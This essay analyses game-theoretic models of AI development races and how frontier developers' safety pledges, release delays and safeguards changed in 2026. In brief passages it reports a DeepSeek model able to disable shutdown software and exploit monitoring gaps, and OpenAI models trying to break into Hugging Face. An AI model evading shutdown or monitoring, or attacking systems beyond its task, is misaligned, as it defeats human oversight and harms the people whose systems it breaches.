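Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one of them leads by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

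s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

which rearranges to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if its lead is at least e.

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. A leader at least 0.5 ahead can take every precaution.

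To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With two teams, small leads are more likely than large ones, and the average lead is m/3. If m is at least e, the average chance of disaster is

e/m − e²/(3m²)

This is their general formula, simplified for two teams. With an enmity of 1, reducing m from 2 to 1 halves the average lead and raises the chance of disaster from 0.42 to 0.67. More competitors have a similar effect. If m stays at 2 but five teams race instead of two, the chance of disaster also rises to 0.67, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer together.

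### How many months of lead a developer needs

In the model, a lead of 1 is the distance a team gains by dropping every precaution. Whether seven months is a long lead therefore depends on how much time the precautions take.

The following table gives the share of precautions that a leader can take when enmity is 1. The leads from the earlier illustrative model of catching up are 7 months without a research-synthesis tool, 6.25 months with one, and 12.25 months with both a tool and a six-month embargo.

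| Time that full precautions take | 6.25-month lead | 7-month lead | 12.25-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 52% | 58% | 100% |
| 24 months | 26% | 29% | 51% |

The tool makes no difference in the first row, because the leader has time for every precaution with or without it. The tool matters most when full precautions take somewhat longer than the lead.

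The model also assumes that a winner with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so its percentages are far too high to be forecasts. Suppose such a winner would cause a disaster only one time in ten. The follower would then have less to fear from skipping precautions, and unless enmity was very low, the leader could take precautions only up to s = D, the same shares as in the table. If full precautions took 12 months, the tool would raise the chance of disaster from about 4.2 to 4.8 percent, a small increase that would still matter if the disaster were bad enough.

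### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less about capabilities. With two teams, enmity set to 1 and m set to 2, the chance of disaster is 0 if neither team knows either team's capability, 0.33 if each knows only its own, and 0.42 if each knows both.

A team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning. In this example, cutting its safety slightly would raise that chance a little, but the added danger of a victory would cancel the gain, even at full safety. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if that capability is low, so a dangerous victory requires both teams to have drawn low capabilities. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the follower is close, which happens much more often than both teams drawing low capabilities. If m is 10, for example,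 the chance of disaster is about 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

The order can reverse when enmity is lower. With enmity at 0.5 and m at 1.5, the chance is 0.30 under public information and 0.33 under private information.

Leading developers now publish benchmark scores but withhold training methods. In the model, withholding methods protects the lead, while publishing scores reveals its size. A developer can calm a race by showing that it is far ahead, but may provoke its rival by showing that it is only slightly ahead.

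### Luck

In the basic model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They model two states competing for a military technology such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. If the first state's score is ahead of the second's by k, its chance of winning is

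1 / (1 + e^(−bk))

where the e in this one formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and b is the decisiveness of the race. A score that is 0.2 ahead gives a 55 percent chance of winning if b is 1, 73 percent if b is 5 and 98 percent if b is 20. As b grows without limit, the states behave exactly as in the basic model.

Luck makes a close race much safer. When two states know that they have equal capabilities, the basic model predicts no precautions at all. In the model with luck, each state chooses a safety level of

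s = 2 / (b × enmity)

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, tied states take every precaution if b is 2, about 37 percent of them if b is 6, and 11 percent if b is 20. Cutting corners is attractive only if it reliably wins the race.

Luck also changes the result about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information about states' capabilities is riskier than private information when b is above 6 and safer when b is below 6.

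A state that wrongly believes it is behind may take unnecessary risks. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it shows how secrecy can speed up a race that openness might have slowed.

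Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates became more certain, the American programme became more secretive and more willing to take risks. The AI race may be changing in the same way. Developers can predict fairly well what they will gain from more compute, which makes the race more decisive, but they can't predict who will find the next important training method.

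The loser's precautions may matter too. In the basic model, the loser never builds its AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states test the technology, so overall safety depends partly on the loser. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. These races are closer to the present situation in AI, where followers release their models a few months after the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats the follower as a separate source of catastrophe once its AI passes a dangerous level. A leader with a long lead can make its own model safe, but the follower still reaches that level later.

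### Followers that gamble

So far, the danger has come mostly from a leader under pressure, but a follower can also be dangerous because it is losing. Even in the model with luck, if decisiveness times enmity is 1.5, tied states take every precaution, but a follower with less than a one-in-three chance of winning does not. Its own recklessness can cause a disaster only if it wins, which it probably won't, so it risks little by skipping precautions to improve its chances.

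Stafford, Trager and Dafoe focus on this in their draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up at random times. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and can use more safely. At the third level, it can deploy without risk.

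They compare a race in which the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1 with one in which both are at level 2. A desperate follower at level 1 may deploy a version that it barely understands. If it catches up before deploying, it can deploy an equally powerful version much more safely, so narrowing the gap reduces the risk. But a less desperate follower waits at level 1. Once it catches up, both states have a reason to deploy, so narrowing the gap increases the risk.

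The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the follower's weaker technology would settle the race in a given period.

- If the product is high, the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie.
- If the product is moderate, the tie is more dangerous.
- If it is no more than twice the risk of deploying a well-understood version, both states wait until the technology is safe.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where a well-understood version carries little risk, the newest version carries moderate risk, and knowledge grows slowly enough or quickly enough. They also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome, so real races could be more dangerous.

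An experiment with human players provides some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a safe move takes a company one step forward, and an unsafe move takes it one and a half steps but makes a setback for that company more likely. Players don't know how many rounds the race will last. They risk only their own winnings, so the results are better evidence of the temptation to gamble than of how people would act if a mistake could harm everyone.

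These results suggest that research-synthesis tools could turn a company that is now slightly too far behind to be a threat into one. Stafford and colleagues warn that greater openness could do this by giving some chance to followers that had none. But a little more knowledge might make a company that is already close and desperate safer.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom expected gaps between AI developers to close mainly through published research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he considers what would happen if developers promptly released their code and published their scientific ideas. They would all have the same algorithms and differ only in compute and data. More developers would be close to the front in the last stage of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

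Bostrom sees two dangers in a shorter lead. First, the leader would lose the option of pausing. If a safety method took six months to design and test after the rest of the system was finished, a leader less than six months ahead could do that work only by letting a less careful developer pass it. Second, the leader would lose the option of using a safety method that makes its AI worse. If the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer would need a large lead to use it and stay ahead.

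He also expects openness to have benefits. Outside experts could examine the systems, which may help safety work more than capability work, because developers find it easier to fool themselves about safety than about performance. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety for the public good. And if all developers expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI, losing the race is less bad for them, which lowers enmity in the basic model. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can adopt a safety level of 0.25 if enmity is 0.8, and 0.5 if enmity is 0.4. Openness that halved both the lead and enmity would leave the safety level unchanged.

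On balance, Bostrom thinks openness about code and science is good in the short term but could be harmful near the end of the race. Early openness does less damage because most of what developers publish would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A developer could therefore start open and close later. But if everyone expects it to close, its openness is no longer a believable promise to share the benefits.

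Leading developers have since become much less open, and the models help explain why followers have not. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. A developer that releases its model gains from outside contributions and a better reputation, but its competitors learn from the release.

Suppose a leader has 10 points and two followers have 6 and 5. If the first follower releases its AI model, it gains 2 points, the second follower gains 3 and the leader gains half a point. The first follower is then 2.5 points behind the leader instead of 4, so the release is worthwhile even though the second follower gains more. If the leader releases its AI model and gains 2 points while the first follower gains 3, the leader's lead shrinks from 4 points to 3. The formal model therefore predicts that followers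 will publish more than leaders.

### What a large lead might be spent on

Bostrom also sees a benefit in a closer race, because a developer with a large lead might use it to gain power over everyone else. He argues that tighter competition makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and notes that this was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. But he adds that a world with many powerful developers might be unable to agree on limits to dangerous technology, and on balance he expects a closer race to do more harm than good.

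Fear of such a takeover can make a race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a key issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. This concern might lead otherwise responsible competitors to cut corners. Enmity may therefore grow with the lead, whereas the basic model assumes it stays fixed. If a lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and this alarms the follower enough to double its enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

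A leader might also use its lead to go faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader uses up its safety margin if it stops and preserves it if it continues. A company that always saves its margin for later will never use it for safety.

A developer with a large lead may waste it on speed, but closer competition doesn't obviously solve this problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, so a small lead may also force the leader to hurry.

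### Whether near-equals can agree to slow down

Two developers with similar capabilities might agree to slow down together, in which case neither would need a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when this could happen without government help. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

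Under the *pacing* strategy, the follower always runs at full speed. The leader runs to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold.

Suppose safety advances by 0.5 units a year and the leader has paused 0.4 units above it. Safety needs 0.8 years to catch up. A follower 0.3 units behind the leader, advancing by 1 unit a year, draws level after 0.3 years. In the basic model, the leader could no longer be careful at that point, but here the two firms can pause together for the remaining 0.5 years.

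Each firm must be frightened enough of a disaster to prefer this. At the safety threshold, joint pacing is worth at least as much to the firms as joint racing if

disaster rate ≥ (1 − g) × profit growth

where the disaster rate is the constant annual risk equivalent to that of racing, and profit growth is the rate at which each firm's profits would grow if both ran at full speed. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and g is 0.5, racing adds 10 percentage points of growth. Joint pacing is then better for both if racing carries an annual risk of at least 10 percent. If the risk is too low, the firms race however close they are. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

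Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their latest capabilities. The longer a firm can develop in secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. This is a problem in practice because leading developers sometimes use a model internally for months before releasing one of similar ability.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about closely matched rivals. It models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level, each is tempted to race before the other does, and both race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause however large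 or small the gap between them.

The two models differ mainly in whether a competitor can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks a pause gains only a little before its rival notices and starts racing too. In the other model, states choose only once, so a state that pauses cannot respond if its rival races. Competitors that are nearly equal should therefore find it easier to agree to pause if they can watch each other closely and change course quickly.

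Stafford and Trager, in their draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022), argue that a moderate gap may be best for reaching an agreement. They consider a deal, like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the follower gives up trying to build the most dangerous technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The follower would rather try to win if it is very close, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries if it is very far ahead. In one of their examples, where winning is very valuable, the deal works when the follower is two discoveries behind, but not when it is one or three behind.

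A shared discovery can sustain such a deal when cash can't, because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Research-synthesis tools might bring a distant follower close enough for the leader to want a deal. But they would also give the follower some of what the leader could have offered, leaving the leader with only its unpublished methods to bargain with.

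### Safety methods that reach followers

A tool that finds published training methods can also find published safety methods. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques good almost without qualification, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. A trailing developer that can easily copy a safety method has less reason to leave it out.

Shared safety work could also help the leader by reducing the time that precautions take. In the earlier table, where full precautions took 12 months, shortening the lead from 7 to 6.25 months cut the leader's safety from 58 to 52 percent. If the same tools reduced those 12 months to 10.7, safety would return to 58 percent, and any larger reduction would raise it further. So the tools could make a race safer even while they shorten the lead, if they help safety research about as much as they help followers.

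One difficulty is that somebody has to do the safety research before others can copy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay the whole cost and their rivals share the benefit. Tools that make the results easier to copy would further reduce the incentive to do this research. However, a developer loses less when rivals copy its safety research than when they copy its capabilities research, because it also benefits when they avoid a disaster.

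Making a technology safer can also tempt more people to use it. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is low and a gap separates the two states. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys it. If safety research reduces the risk to just under 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements then lower that chance. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do better to wait to share a safety method until it makes a large difference. This applies to technologies that developers are still holding back because of the danger. When developers are already releasing their most powerful models, safer methods reduce the risk.

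### What limits the leader's caution

The models differ in how they treat followers, but the case for a long lead depends mainly on an assumption about the leader. In the basic model, the leader uses its entire lead for safety, because it would lose the whole prize in a disaster and gains nothing by winning sooner than it has to. Competition from the follower is the only thing that keeps it from being more careful.

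A real company might stop its safety work much earlier. Suppose that a leader plans to spend two months on safety whatever its rivals do, because its customers and regulators expect it. A tool that cuts its lead from 7 months to 6.25 would have no effect on its precautions. Competition would begin to reduce its safety work only when the lead fell below two months.

If the leader would instead spend its entire lead on safety work, each week that a follower saves leaves one week less for that work. The same three-week saving could therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the leader would have used the time.

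## What developers have done about safety as rivals drew closer

In the basic race model, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is longer. Developers do sometimes hold a model back while they improve its safeguards. But the leading companies have also weakened their promises to pause, citing competition as one reason. They seem to worry mainly about one another, which would make their lead over trailing developers less important than the claim about catch-up implies.

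### The time between training and release

A developer that uses its lead for safety work should leave some time between finishing a model and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues put this delay at 218 days for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For Anthropic's Mythos they estimate 114 days, from an assumed end of training in mid-February 2026 to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June.

The delay therefore roughly halved, from OpenAI's 218 days to Anthropic's 114, but the whole field had also sped up. In GPT-4's time, a new leading model appeared every 213 days on average, so OpenAI's delay lasted about one interval between releases. In the current era, OpenAI and Anthropic between them have released a leading model every 51 days, so Anthropic's delay lasted more than two intervals. The delays were similar when measured in points on Epoch AI's index. Leading models would gain about 3.6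 points in 218 days at the older rate of 6 points a year, and about 4.4 points in 114 days at the newer rate of 14.

OpenAI said at GPT-4's launch that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to some cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says it then spent a few months improving its safeguards against misuse until they were strong enough for a general release. When a customer asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic admits that the filters are stricter than it would like and sometimes stop harmless requests.

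This is a fairly clear case of a developer using time for safety at some cost to its business. Anthropic also waited after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a similar jump in cyber capability, so it did not need an undisputed lead to wait.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version of the model less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of that version, Fable 5, on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). CyberScoop reports that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what had alarmed the government, so the order may not mean that Anthropic hurried.

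Release delays are a poor measure of safety effort. A company may spend the months between training and release making a model cheaper to run, or waiting for enough chips to serve it. The delay also excludes safety work done before training ends. Automation may partly explain the 2025 reports, mentioned by The Decoder, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was automating more of its tests, and an automated test can take hours where a team of people took weeks.

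Delaying a model's release also doesn't reduce the dangers of using it inside the company. Employees can usually use the model during the delay, and they may be using it to help build its successor. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, advises OpenAI to assess these dangers before it uses a model widely inside the company.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards the company requires for models capable of severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level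 more protective".

The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its weak point is probably the condition about overall risk. If a rival's model already helps people write malicious software, OpenAI could argue that a second such model would add little risk. A careless competitor could therefore give OpenAI a reason to loosen its own rules, even without overtaking it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment. The original policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it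 thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to do alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the change: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy also says that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so Anthropic was preparing for a closer race rather than reacting to a particular rival that had caught up.

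In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons:

- It could not tell whether its models had passed some of the thresholds. They did well enough on quick biology tests that Anthropic could no longer call the risk low, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results.
- Governments had done little about AI safety, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
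- Some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND says that nobody can yet protect a model's weights against the most capable states.

The last of these would be a problem no matter how far ahead Anthropic was. The first arose partly because more powerful models were available by the time the laboratory studies finished. A developer with a year's lead could have waited for clearer results.

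Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay, which applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. As written, this is very close to how the leader behaves in the basic race model. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

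The first promise depends on the nearest competitor, which is unlikely to be a trailing developer. In November 2026, OpenAI and Google were both within five points of Anthropic on the Intelligence Index. Suppose OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic and Moonshot is six. A research-synthesis tool that cuts Moonshot's lag to five and a quarter months does not change how long Anthropic has before a competitor catches up.

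Moonshot's lag would matter much more if the leading American companies agreed to slow down together, because their lead over the Chinese companies would limit how long they could wait. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind voiced support for a possible pause in 2026. But each attached heavy conditions, including that companies in several countries, China among them, stop at the same time under verifiable terms.

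A shared waiting period would be a smaller step. According to Clark, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that frontier developers let an American standards body review their models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. If all the leaders waited 30 days, none would lose ground to the others, and a follower six months behind would still be five months behind.

### The dispute over Anthropic

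In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, but the Future of Life Institute, which considered evidence up to 3 June, still urged it to reverse the change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

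On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and quietly weakening its pledges. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center also says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

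Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, when a researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. In February, Anthropic had argued that its policy did a lot of good even though parts of it failed. The policy pushed the company to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require them.

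Anthropic and its critics partly agree. The Future of Life Institute's index ranks Anthropic first, even though the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded companies for the index. Both sides also accept that competition makes it harder for one company to stop alone. They disagree about whether a company that believes this should be racing at all, and the size of its lead would not settle that question.

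### Safeguards on followers' models

A developer that catches up also decides what safeguards to put on its own model. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. K3 was much less capable than the best American models, but the evaluators judged that it could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks if directed to and given initial access. Moonshot, K3's developer, released the model's weights before the end of the month.

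The institutes switched off the American safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the test does not show how much better those safeguards are. The American companies leave the safeguards on for the public and can tighten them after a release.

This is harder with an open-weight model. Many safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's computers. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests. For this reason, it tests open-weight models without classifiers and closed models through their developers' services. Moonshot could train K3 itself to refuse more requests, but users with enough skill can often train such refusals away. Releasing the weights may therefore affect misuse more than finishing the model a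 few weeks earlier or later.

The leaders' safeguards may even have limited what K3 can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced questions about cyberattacks, so if Moonshot distilled Fable 5, which is disputed, it would have collected few answers to them.

For the Future of Life Institute's broader comparison of safety practices, seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence such as risk tests, safety frameworks, internal governance and public reporting.

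| Company | Country | Grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
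| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

The three leading developers have the three highest grades. That would make sense if a lead gave companies room to be careful, but the leaders also have more money and staff, and governments watch them more closely. The other companies' grades don't follow a simple pattern by lead or country. Two Chinese companies scored above xAI, and Mistral came last although European law on AI safety is relatively strict.

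The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. Reviewers could have missed precautions that these companies never described. Moonshot, whose progress caused the most concern in 2026, has no grade.

Chinese companies publish very little about safety tests. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of the 31 had results by launch day. The companies may have tested more models privately. The institute says the Chinese grades mostly reflect national regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. If so, Chinese law may affect these companies' precautions more than their place in the race does.

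Some trailing developers have improved their safety controls. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. A more capable model needs better controls to remain as safe as its predecessor, so the danger from DeepSeek's models could grow even as their safeguards improve.

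### The gap as time for defenders

Pilz and colleagues pointed out that a lead also gives people outside the race time to prepare. UK AISI makes the same argument about cyberattacks, saying that defenders can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same abilities from an open model that lacks the safeguards. This time matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

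Leaders can lengthen this window without slowing their followers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, give defenders early use of strong models. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model seven months after the first defenders get access to the closed one. Defenders who wait another two months for the public version have only five. If a research-synthesis tool makes the open-weight model arrive three weeks sooner, the leader can make up the lost time by admitting defenders three weeks earlier. Anthropic had time to do this with Mythos Preview, which its employees had been using for at least five weeks before Project Glasswing began.

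More time helps only if defenders use it. A large software company might fix a flaw within days, but a hospital might take a year to install the fix, so neither six and a quarter months nor seven would be enough for the hospital.

Open models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that the model-hosting platform Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI models tried to break into it in July 2026. Because a defender can run such a model on its own machines, no outside filter will wrongly flag the defensive work as an attack.

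Open weights also help safety researchers, who can study a model's internal calculations, check whether its safeguards survive further training, and repeat one another's experiments without asking the developer. For example, while K3 was available only through a hosted service, Moonshot's setup of that service limited the British and American institutes to a selection of their cyber tests. AISI planned to run its fuller comparison once the weights were public.

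Much of this research would work nearly as well on a six-month-old model, although some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Attackers have more to gain than researchers do from having the newest model. It seems reasonable to delay releasing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities while leaving less capable models open, though developers would have to agree on which models to delay.

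### Separating competition from politics and money

The leaders loosened their rules while several pressures on them were growing. By the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the US government was already giving more weight to competitiveness than to safety. Anthropic and OpenAI later prepared to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) describes both as struggling to balance safety research with building models that win customers. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its offering. A company hoping to raise that much has a reason to release models quickly even if no rival is close behind.

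The timing does not suggest that trailing developers were the main reason the four American companies weakened their pledges. Epoch AI's estimates show that the lag of open-weight models had barely changed by then. The companies could have been reacting to a forecast, as Anthropic's wording suggests, or to one another. Neither Anthropic's policy nor its post explaining the policy mentions research-synthesis tools or rivals learning from published papers.

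A sudden change in the lead caused by something outside the race would be more informative. The suspension of Fable 5 came close to this, because a government order held Anthropic back rather than a rival's progress. If leads determine safety work, OpenAI and Google should have had a little more room for caution during the suspension, and Anthropic a little less after it. Checking this would require monthly figures on the staff and compute each company devoted to safety. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the government soon put similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol.
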